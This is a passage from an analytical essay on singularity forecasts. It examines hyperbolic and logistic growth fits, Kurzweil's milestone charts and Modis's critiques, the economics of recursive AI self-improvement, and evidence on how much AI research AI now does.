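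This can lead to two incompatible forecasts. Bellina and colleagues distinguish writers who expect growth to slow before the date, because a finite world cannot support it, from writers who expect a leap to something new. Heylighen belongs to the second group, since he interprets 2040 as the moment when the internet becomes a "global brain" for humanity. If either a slowdown or a leap would confirm the forecast, a planner can learn very little from the curve about which to prepare for.

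The timing is almost as flexible. Johansen and Sornette count the peak in population growth around 1970 as the start of the transition, about 80 years before their date. They point out that 80 years is only 4% of the period their data cover. That is fair on a scale of two thousand years, but someone planning a pension or a power station would want to know which decade the change would come in. Since hyperbolic growth must stop before it becomes infinite, the date is best understood as the latest time the old pattern could end. It may end much earlier, as it did for population.

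Bellina and colleagues question whether there is a singularity at all. They argue that births and inventions happen one at a time, and that growth computed step by step instead of continuously is finite at every date. Their stepwise model puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, and so continues past the year in which their continuous curve becomes infinite.

This is mathematically correct, but it solves only part of the problem. In a model of population with yearly steps, growth would still reach 100% a year at some point, and eight steps later there would be more people than atoms in the Earth. In reality, limits such as food, space or parents' wishes prevent this, and Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that their equations contain no such limits.

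### Charlemagne's forecast and the choice of data

Critics object to the whole method because a curve with a singularity can be fitted at many points in history. Bellina and colleagues write that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. If so, both dates would have been wrong, and the predicted date would have depended on when someone did the calculation.

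But they have misread the 1960 article. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday *to within* 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures are margins of error around 2027, which was more than 1,200 years away in Charlemagne's time. The margin is about a quarter of the time remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon. The example therefore favours the formula, since forecasts made in different centuries would have agreed. However, the article does not include the calculation, and Charlemagne had no estimates of the world's population to work with.

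A better objection still holds after the correction. The 1960 forecast used the longest record and had the narrowest margin, about ten years, yet the growth rate peaked within a few years of the article. The data had fit the curve for a thousand years without any sign of that peak.

Bellina and colleagues also refitted the main series themselves, and here their case is much stronger.

| Data | Earlier date | Date after refitting | Stated margin of the refit |
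|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2026.87, from data to 1958 | 2084, from data for 1000–2020 | 0.6 years |
| World output | 2005, from data for 1–1973 | 2048, from data for 700–2018 | 0.4 years |
| Panov's 20 transitions | 2027 | 2016 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil and Modis's 27 milestones | 2029 | 2058 | 18 years |

The dates move by between 11 and 57 years, far more than most of the margins of error. These margins measure only how precisely the data determine the curve, assuming the curve has the right form. They leave out the main risk, which is that growth may have stopped following a hyperbola. Panov's singularity date fell in the past because the last interval in the fit began in 1950.

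The two refits with the smallest margins do not describe recent growth well. The population curve is made to match the actual population in 2020, but it then gives 4.0 billion people for 1960, a third too many. At 8 billion people, it adds more than 120 million a year, whereas Bellina and colleagues put the real increase in the early 2020s at about 75 million. They regard these figures as consistent, despite the large gap.

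Their check on world output uses a growth equation that lacks a factor of two. A curve of the form 1/(t₀ − t)² grows at a yearly rate of 2 divided by the number of years left until t₀. They calculate that 27.7 years were left in 2018, so output should have been growing by 7.2% a year. Without the factor of two, they get about 3.5%, which is close to the actual 3%.

The same relation also gives the date that a growth rate implies. An economy growing at 3% a year is 2/0.03, or about 67 years, from its singularity. If it is still growing at 3% a decade later, it is still about 67 years away, so the implied date is now ten years later. Population grows by a little under 1% a year, and the same calculation gives about 105 years. Because that rate is falling, the implied date moves later by more than a year each year.

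## The sceptical view: growth that levels off and milestones chosen by the forecaster

Two of the series that Bellina and colleagues refitted were lists of historical milestones, which depend on who picks the events. Kurzweil based a well-known chart in his 2005 book on the same kind of list. His most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland and compiled much of the data for that chart.

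### Kurzweil's chart and its sources

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives the number of years since each event, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number of years by the same factor. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration, first in biology and then in technology.

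The choice of events accounts for part of this. From the reptiles to modern people, the chart lists mammals, primates, apes, great apes, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and the modern subspecies. The classification gets finer as it approaches people, and finer groups usually branched off more recently and closer together in time. A chart of squid ancestry made in the same way would probably show events speeding up towards the squid.

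Kurzweil expected this kind of objection. He writes that the line does not depend on his own choice of milestones, and he adds a chart combining fifteen lists from sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points in this chart scatter more widely, but the trend is the same.

Modis had gathered most of these lists for two earlier articles, and he did not think they could support such a conclusion. He writes in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) that he looked for independent sources but "did not succeed very well". The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer gave him a list without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and the other twelve influenced both of these lists. One came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered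 the whole period with its own dates. Most of the others came from specialists who each covered part of it, so an event that mattered within one discipline could count as much as one that changed the world. Kurzweil then raised the number to fifteen by adding Modis's average of thirteen of the others as a separate list.

Modis also objects to R², the measure of correlation that Kurzweil prints on his graphs. If a formula gives 1, 2 and 3 where the true values are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect although every value is wrong by a factor of ten. This matters less for a curve fitted to the data, because fitting removes such errors. But two quite different curves can both have a high R² over the same period and diverge afterwards.

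### Why a list made today gives a straight line

Recent events are overrepresented in any list of milestones made today, partly because people have better records of them and partly because nobody yet knows which will matter. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls a woman who told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. He writes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

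Suppose a town has had one notable event every year for 2,000 years, with no acceleration, and a local historian picks nine of those events as turning points.

| Event | Years ago | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Roman fort | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Abbey | 900 | 550 |
| Market charter | 350 | 160 |
| Canal | 190 | 115 |
| Hospital | 75 | 35 |
| Bypass | 40 | 25 |
| Shopping centre | 15 | 7 |
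| Sports hall | 8 | 5 |
| Skate park | 3 | |

On Kurzweil's axes, these events form almost a straight line. The reason is that if an event happened T years ago, the next one on the list must fall between then and now, so the interval cannot be longer than T. If the historian tends to pick a next event that lies a fraction f of the way to the present, then

interval = f · T, and so log(interval) = log T + log f

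This is a straight line with a slope of 1. Even if the fraction varies between 30% and 90%, the points move up or down by less than half a power of ten, which is hard to see on a chart that spans about nine.

Such a line also converges on the year someone drew it. If each interval between milestones is half the time remaining until the present, infinitely many milestones should already have happened. Read literally, the chart puts the singularity at about 2000, not 2045.

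In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) dates the 28 milestones he distilled from the lists, counting back from 2000. The typical interval between milestones is 51% of the time remaining until 2000, and all but the last interval are between 35% and 75%. The table repeats the calculation for the most recent intervals with three different end dates. If the milestones follow a straight line, the percentages in each column must be roughly the same.

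| Interval | End date 1900 | End date 2000 | End date 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to Greek democracy | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Greek democracy to the number zero | 43% | 41% | 40% |
| Zero to the printing press | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| Printing press to the steam engine | 72% | 59% | 54% |
| Steam engine to modern physics | | 55% | 46% |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy | | 50% | 34% |
| Nuclear energy to the internet | | 90% | 47% |

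A historian in 1900 could have used the first four intervals to draw much the same line, with 1900 as the end date. Everything before the steam engine is so long ago that it fits an end date of 1900, 2000 or 2045. Only the last three intervals can distinguish between 2000 and 2045, and they fit 2045 slightly better, mostly because of the 90% in the last row. Panov's method is better in this respect because it estimates the end date from the data, but it too has only a few recent intervals to work from.

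Kurzweil's reply about independent lists therefore does not settle the matter. Even if fifteen people had compiled their lists separately, they would all have looked back from the late twentieth century, and averaging would not remove their shared bias. Lists written in 1700 or 1850 would be a better check, because if the acceleration towards 2045 is real, they should point to the same end date.

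Estimates of population and output, which do not depend on a choice of milestones, also show long-run acceleration. But the chart is poor evidence for how smooth that acceleration has been and for when it might end.

### Logistic growth and the "knee"

Modis's second argument is that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that all natural growth is logistic. He points out that even an explosion has a beginning, a middle and an end. Modis writes that Kurzweil mocks forecasters who extend straight lines but does the same thing on logarithmic paper.

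Kurzweil accepts that computing has a ceiling but thinks it is very far off, so Modis tries to show that it is close. Modis starts from Kurzweil's "knee", the point where growth seems to turn explosive. A pure exponential has no knee, but Modis asks where people have seen one in processes whose ceilings are known or widely expected.

| Process | Level at the "knee", as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
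| World population, if the explosion began in 1950 | 28% |
| World population, if it began in the seventeenth century | 8% |
| Cumulative oil production in the United States | 10% |
| Transistors on a chip | about 3% |

Modis concludes from these cases that growth after the knee is always less than a hundredfold. He takes Kurzweil's projection of 6 × 10^23 operations a second for a supercomputer in 2045, treats that year as the knee, and puts the final ceiling below 10^25, although a full hundredfold increase would give 6 × 10^25. Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 and beyond.

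The rule has a poor record. In 2005 Kurzweil thought technology was just reaching the knee, so computing per dollar should have had less than a hundredfold growth left. By his later measurement, it had grown 11,200-fold by about 2023. Modis can avoid this result by placing the knee in 2045, but the rule can't locate a ceiling if the forecaster is free to choose the starting point. Modis also applied the rule to milestones, with the knee at the time of writing. He predicted four new ones by about 2020, the last of them arriving at a rate of two a year, but by his own later count there were none until 2023.

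His figures have changed as well. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, puts the knee at no more than about 13% of the ceiling, which rules out his earlier 28% for population. The ceiling of nine billion people behind that earlier figure also looks too low, because the world's population would pass nine billion in the mid-2030s at its present pace of growth. If he can misjudge the ceiling for population, his best-documented example, the ceilings for newer technologies must be far less certain.

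### A chain of S-curves or a single one

Kurzweil answers the logistic argument by saying that a new S-curve starts as the old one ends, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The combined trend can then stay exponential even though each curve levels off. Suppose each method improves computing a hundredfold before it runs out. If each takes 20 years, the overall doubling time stays at about three years. But if the second method takes 40 years and the third takes 80, the doubling time lengthens to about six years and then to twelve. So a chain of S-curves does not guarantee exponential growth, which also depends on how quickly each new method delivers its gains.

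Growth rates can help distinguish a chain of S-curves from a single large one. The percentage growth rate falls throughout a single logistic curve, whereas in a chain it falls as each method ages and rises when the next takes over. Kurzweil's data on computing rule out a single simple logistic curve, because the doubling time shortened during the twentieth century. It has since lengthened, which could reflect a pause between two methods or the approach of a ceiling common to all methods. Only a later rise in the growth rate would distinguish the two.

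Planners can look for evidence without waiting for the recovery. If a successor is on its way, engineers should already have working versions that are improving faster than the old method, even if they still perform worse. But if every method draws on the same limited supply of money, energy or researchers, the whole chain may follow one larger S-curve. Fitting curves to past data is less useful, because an analyst who can use any number of S-curves can match almost any history of growth.

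Modis offers another explanation for Kurzweil's rising growth rates. Kurzweil divides performance by price, and if performance rises along one logistic while price falls along another, the ratio can mislead. Modis is right that analysts should examine the two parts separately. But the ratio of two logistics does not have to level off. If performance is K/(1 + e^(−at)) and price is c/(1 + e^(at)), then

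performance / price = (K/c) · e^(at)

The ratio of performance to price follows an exact exponential that never slows, because the price keeps falling towards zero after performance reaches its ceiling. Modis needs a lowest possible price to give the ratio a ceiling.

### Entropy, complexity and the next milestone

Modis tried to put the case for levelling off on a physical basis in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which first appeared in 2022. He borrows an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. When someone stirs cream into coffee, entropy, or disorder, rises until the two are fully mixed. Complexity, which Modis treats informally as how hard something is to describe, is low at the start, high while the cream swirls, and low again at the end. He proposes that complexity C is the rate at which entropy S grows:

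C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell-shaped one. To measure complexity in history, he assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next. The complexity added is therefore 1 divided by that interval, in arbitrary units. He fits a bell curve and an exponential to these values, with the milestone number instead of the year on the horizontal axis, and converts both into dates.

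| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The two curves fit the past about equally well, except at the last point. Modis argued that the exponential had failed because nothing as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy had appeared for 25 years. In 2025 he decided that AI was such a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He moved his forecast for the next milestone to between 2050 and 2052. One milestone in 2023 is still closer to the bell curve than to the exponential, which predicted five by 2021.

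However, Modis both made the forecast and judged the result. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) groups AI with big data and social media as a single milestone, although he had once questioned whether Facebook belonged on the list. He dates milestones by their effect on society, which favours 2023 for AI, but his claim that complexity is at its peak depends on that date. If he had chosen 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the interval after the internet would be 17 years instead of 28. The complexity of the internet milestone would then be 0.059, far above the peak of about 0.038 on his fitted curve.

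His newer data share some of the faults he had found in Kurzweil's. For the 2025 paper, Modis started from Sagan's list, Boyer's, and one that he and a colleague had written. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, but a language model trained on existing histories is hardly an independent source. He replies to the problem of fading memory that the shape of his curve depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that this period is too short for anyone to have forgotten its greatest events. That is reasonable, but six events are not many to base a forecast on.

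No date follows from the physics either. Stirred coffee becomes uniform because nothing new enters the cup, whereas the Earth will keep receiving energy from the sun for billions of years. Modis grants that the evolution he describes happens in an open system and that his equation does not always hold. By 2026 he was calling the milestone method a heuristic and saying that whether acceleration continues "remains an open question".

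### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, avoid hand-picked turning points by counting notable AI systems in a database that covers 1950 to 2023. They fit the running total with a sum of three logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and speed.

| Wave | Ceiling, in systems | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
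| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 |

The third wave is the era of deep learning, when developers train large neural networks on data. On the fitted curve, new systems appear fastest at the midpoint, in about 2024, and the wave fades between 2035 and 2040. Jin and colleagues conclude that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. As a check, they fitted the number of AI papers that researchers post online and got nearly the same midpoint. They also expect the numbers of internet users and of transistors per graphics chip to approach saturation after 2035, which would limit the data and computing power available for training.

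The sum of three logistics fits much better than a plain exponential. But a formula of the kind Johansen and Sornette used, which has a finite-time singularity, fits almost as well. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it gets 168.9 and the logistics get 168.6. The data therefore barely distinguish a model in which growth levels off from one that breaks down at a finite time.

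The ceiling is uncertain too, because the data end in 2023, before the estimated midpoint, so the third wave had not yet begun to slow when they fitted it. The conclusion also assumes that no fourth wave arrives in time. In their results, each wave began before the previous one had finished and was several times larger. They expect another breakthrough eventually, which makes their model a chain of S-curves much like Kurzweil's.

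It is too early for the main forecast to have failed. The fitted curve implies almost no slowdown by 2026, with about 93 new systems that year compared with 96 a year at the peak, followed by a fall to 28 in 2035. AI systems have kept improving through 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't contradict the forecast, because the curve is fitted to the number of systems and not to what they can do. One of the supporting fits has already gone wrong. It puts the midpoint for papers on language processing in 2022, which implies about a third fewer new papers in 2025 than in 2022, but large language models have led to many more.

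### What to count

A trend in one technology may be a poor guide to the progress of a whole civilisation. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) gives a doubling time of 18 months for the complexity of computers, but about 20 years for what the biologists call human functional complexity. At those rates, computer complexity would grow about 100 million-fold between 2005 and 2045, and human functional complexity only fourfold. Kurzweil's date relies on a rate like the one for computers, so the gap strengthens More's objection that society may lag behind.

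Sharov and Gordon also show how much the measure matters in biology. Some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than a human cell, so total DNA would rank them above people. Sharov and Gordon count only functional DNA without repeats, and find that it doubled about every 376 million years. They extend this trend back to a single pair of DNA letters and conclude that life began 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They accept this date and suggest that life came from space. Other biologists have proposed that early evolution was faster. If so, the result shows the risk of long extrapolations.

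Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, estimates in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) that, by the measure he chose, the rate of innovation peaked in 1873. He thinks technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2005 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. According to Reason (2005), he used a list of 7,200 innovations since the end of the Dark Ages and American patents per head. Patents per head peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to three-quarters of the peak by 1999.

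Huebner divides the number of innovations by the world's population, which was more than four times as large in 2005 as in 1873, so a constant number of innovations a year would look like a fall of over three-quarters. A decline per head would weaken Kremer's loop, in which more people produce more ideas, but it does not show that the total has fallen. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent law changed a great deal over the period. It also reports that Huebner's index correlates strongly, at 0.865, with figures that the writer Charles Murray collected for another purpose. That makes careless counting less likely, but historians may take decades to recognise recent innovations, which would affect both sets of figures.

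John Smart, who heads a foundation that studies accelerating change, objected that Huebner misses the computation hidden in ordinary products. His example in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) is the modern car, whose design and supply chain depend on calculations that nobody lists as inventions. Huebner replied that an innovation too small for historians to notice is "probably a minor event". The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, quoted in *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed, bandwidth and the cost of computing. He said that only some of these had grown exponentially. His approach is the most useful for a planner because it replaces a single verdict on progress with quantities that anyone can measure.

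The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about selection in his 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*. Kurzweil plots progress in computing, brain scanning and DNA sequencing, and Aaronson replies that progress in transport and energy seems to have slowed. He accepts that superintelligent machines are possible and shares many of Kurzweil's hopes, but he doubts that the singularity will come before 2045, "or even 2300".

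His main reason is that researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first. Theoretical computer scientists often know exactly what would count as a solution but have no idea how to find one, and even the best can't say how far away it is. He adds that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. From his limited experience of AI research, he guesses that human-level AI will take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allows for black swans.

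He also disputes Vinge's comparison of people with dogs. Above a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. A much faster mind might therefore produce a history that people could follow only in extreme slow motion, but they could still understand it in principle. This is a good argument that such a future would not be completely unknowable, but a planner could not use an explanation that takes a thousand years to read.

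In a comment on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, challenged Aaronson's guess of centuries. He agreed that Moore's law cannot date a breakthrough in AI, but argued that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight looked fifty years away or impossible both a hundred years and five years before it was achieved. If he is right, the difficulty of the problem is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, not to move it later.

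## Whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress

Kurzweil and Modis could forecast opposite futures from much the same data because a growth curve does not show what causes the growth. In Good's intelligence explosion, the cause is machines doing the research that produces better machines. Better machines speed up research, but each advance also tends to make the next one harder to find. Growth accelerates if each doubling of capability speeds up research by more than it adds to the difficulty of the next doubling, and slows if it speeds up research by less.

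### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, and its first doubling of capability takes 12 months. The improved system works twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, so it takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months. The third doubling takes 6.75 months and the fourth about 5. The endless series of doublings adds up to 48 months, so in theory the laboratory reaches infinite capability in four years.

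Swapping the two numbers means that each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling twice as hard. The first four doublings then take 12, 16, 21 and 28 months, and the tenth takes more than 13 years. There is no explosion, even though the AI still designs a better successor every time, as Good required.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this comparison into a formal condition. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. They measure each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Their basic condition is

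a + b · c > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of AI's capability on that discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on capability. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The total is about 1.4 in the first example above and about 0.6 in the second.

The elasticities can change, so a laboratory might pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $4.5 million.

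Even permanent acceleration need not produce a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, highlights the generation time, which is the time needed to complete one feedback loop. Capability cannot become infinite at a definite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If a laboratory always needs three months to build a successor, it gets only four generations a year. Each could still bring a bigger gain than the last. For example, gains of 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold would multiply capability by 1,024 in the first year. That is faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite at every date. Kurzweil's double exponential is in the same class of growth, which Ord thinks researchers have neglected.

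### Walsh's objections

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts that machines will become more intelligent than people but doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to program much of it painfully by hand. He repurposes Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that faster chips alone will not produce more intelligence, since a faster dog still can't play chess. He also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point for rapid improvement.

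His argument from diminishing returns challenges the loop more directly. AI researchers have often made easy gains at the start of a project and then struggled to improve on them. If the gains keep halving, as Good's argument allows, a system can redesign itself forever without passing a fixed ceiling. Finding out whether real AI research follows this pattern requires measuring how quickly the gains shrink.

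Another argument, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that skill at a task is different from the ability to improve that skill. A program that learns to recognise speech does not thereby learn to design better learning algorithms, and people also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better at learning. He added in 2016 that no deep-learning system had improved deep learning itself. That was fair at the time, but AI systems now write much of the code for their successors and have found improvements to training methods, so the argument has lost much of its force. It is still unclear how large those improvements are.

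He also points to limits on computation. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential progress in hardware makes little difference. For example, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders in which to visit 20 cities. If a computer could check them all in a day, a computer a million times faster could check all the orders for only 24 cities in the same time. Walsh concedes that people rarely solve such problems by brute force, and programs with cleverer methods have found the provably shortest route through tens of thousands of points. AI research may not depend on the problems that machines will never solve well.

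Walsh notes that any claim of exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale, since the same growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues have this problem because their capability index has no natural unit. The choice of unit doesn't affect their condition for accelerating algorithms, since the changes it makes to two elasticities cancel out. But it does affect whether capability itself appears to accelerate.

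### The complexity brake

Paul Allen thought the difficulty would come from the subject matter. In a 2011 essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, which Walsh quotes, he argued that researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complex theories as they go deeper into a natural system. He called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow any attempt to understand human cognition.

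Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that Allen had confused the amount of detail in the brain with the complexity of its design. A scientist who wants to model a pancreas, he wrote, does not need to simulate every part of every cell. He also rejected the idea that software hardly improves. Computers solved one benchmark problem in production planning about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

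The example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, at least on a well-defined mathematical problem. It doesn't show how much research the improvement took, though, and Allen's complexity brake works by increasing the research each advance requires. AI developers have since made great progress without understanding the brain, so a brake on neuroscience matters less than Allen supposed. But AI research may have a complexity brake of its own.

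*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as evidence that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research effort. With a constant number of researchers, growth would slow.

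This is a problem for a world that relies on human researchers, but it does not rule out AI speeding up its own progress. Research effort rose eighteenfold over about 20 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took only around 15% more research than the last. If machines could design chips, and their research output doubled whenever chip density did, the speed-up would easily outweigh the extra difficulty. Bloom and his co-authors measured this difficulty with human labour as the main input. An intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can supply the extra labour, and on whether research difficulty rises faster for AI software than for chips.

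### Economic tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for early signs of a singularity in the wider economy. He reasoned that if information technology could easily replace other inputs, its rapid progress would eventually speed up growth in the rest of the economy. Productivity growth should then accelerate, and capital owners should receive a rising share of national income. According to Kendiukhov, the tests Nordhaus published in 2015 tended to show that the singularity was not near. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in a 2021 revision.

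Large language models spread through the economy only after that, but their effect on the figures is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

However, economic statistics might not show the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own progress. It might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while remaining mediocre at most other work. The economy would look much the same until the progress spread to other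 work. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better suited to detecting the consequences of a singularity than its approach inside a few companies.

### How much research AI does now

The companies that build AI supply most of the evidence on how they use it for research, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers moved from pasting code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. The company reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The average engineer merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code is not necessarily better code, and engineers who program faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

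Anthropic has also published an index of the share of research and development that Claude, its AI system, "leads", meaning that it does the work with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported the figure itself and acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. For example, if the easiest quarter of the tasks took up only 10% of the staff's time, handing them all over would raise output by at most about 11%.

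OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which spending on AI for the median researcher rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Both figures measure inputs. They suggest that OpenAI considers the help valuable, but they don't measure how much more its researchers discover.

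The most informative self-reports concern decisions, because choosing a promising experiment is closer to research taste than writing code is. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices of what to do next with those of its models. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

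One of the more transparent outside tests gave a less impressive result. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

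This result fits the metaphor in Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), which compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping with an apple harvest. Cunningham and Shetty note that many observers think AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new model would bring a burst of easy gains, and progress would then stall until the next model could make harder ones. But people had already found many of the easy gains in the contest METR used, so AI agents might do better on a newer problem.

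### Has progress sped up?

If these gains were already producing further gains, AI progress should be accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier analysis gave about 15. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Progress has therefore been fast but fairly steady, even though laboratories used far more AI in their research at the end of the period than at the start.

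More computing and ordinary human research could account for almost all of this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when computing power for training grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. They also cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together these figures imply

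points per year = 6.5 · ln(4 × 3) to 6.5 · ln(5 × 3) ≈ 16 to 18

The observed rate is, if anything, slightly lower, so there is no extra growth for a self-sustaining loop to explain. However, the estimates for compute and algorithms mostly describe the years before 2025, and growth in one could have slowed since then while the other sped up. Epoch also found that the score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. That change began almost a year before the first major coding agents, so AI-led research is unlikely to have caused it.

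Steady growth in the index is fairly good evidence that the loop was weak until recently. It is much weaker evidence about the latest months, because a model released in September 2026 reflects research from earlier in the year, before the laboratories' use of AI rose most steeply.

### The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop itself. For this they rewrite their condition as a product of three terms:

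return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last term is the 6.5 from the index. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

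Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much each point of a model's score raises productivity, so they used a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in programming. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold for a sustained acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

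Most reasons to doubt the 9% estimate imply that it is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's own survey of technical workers gave a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% a point. Staff are also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% a point.

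The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table repeats the calculation with four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
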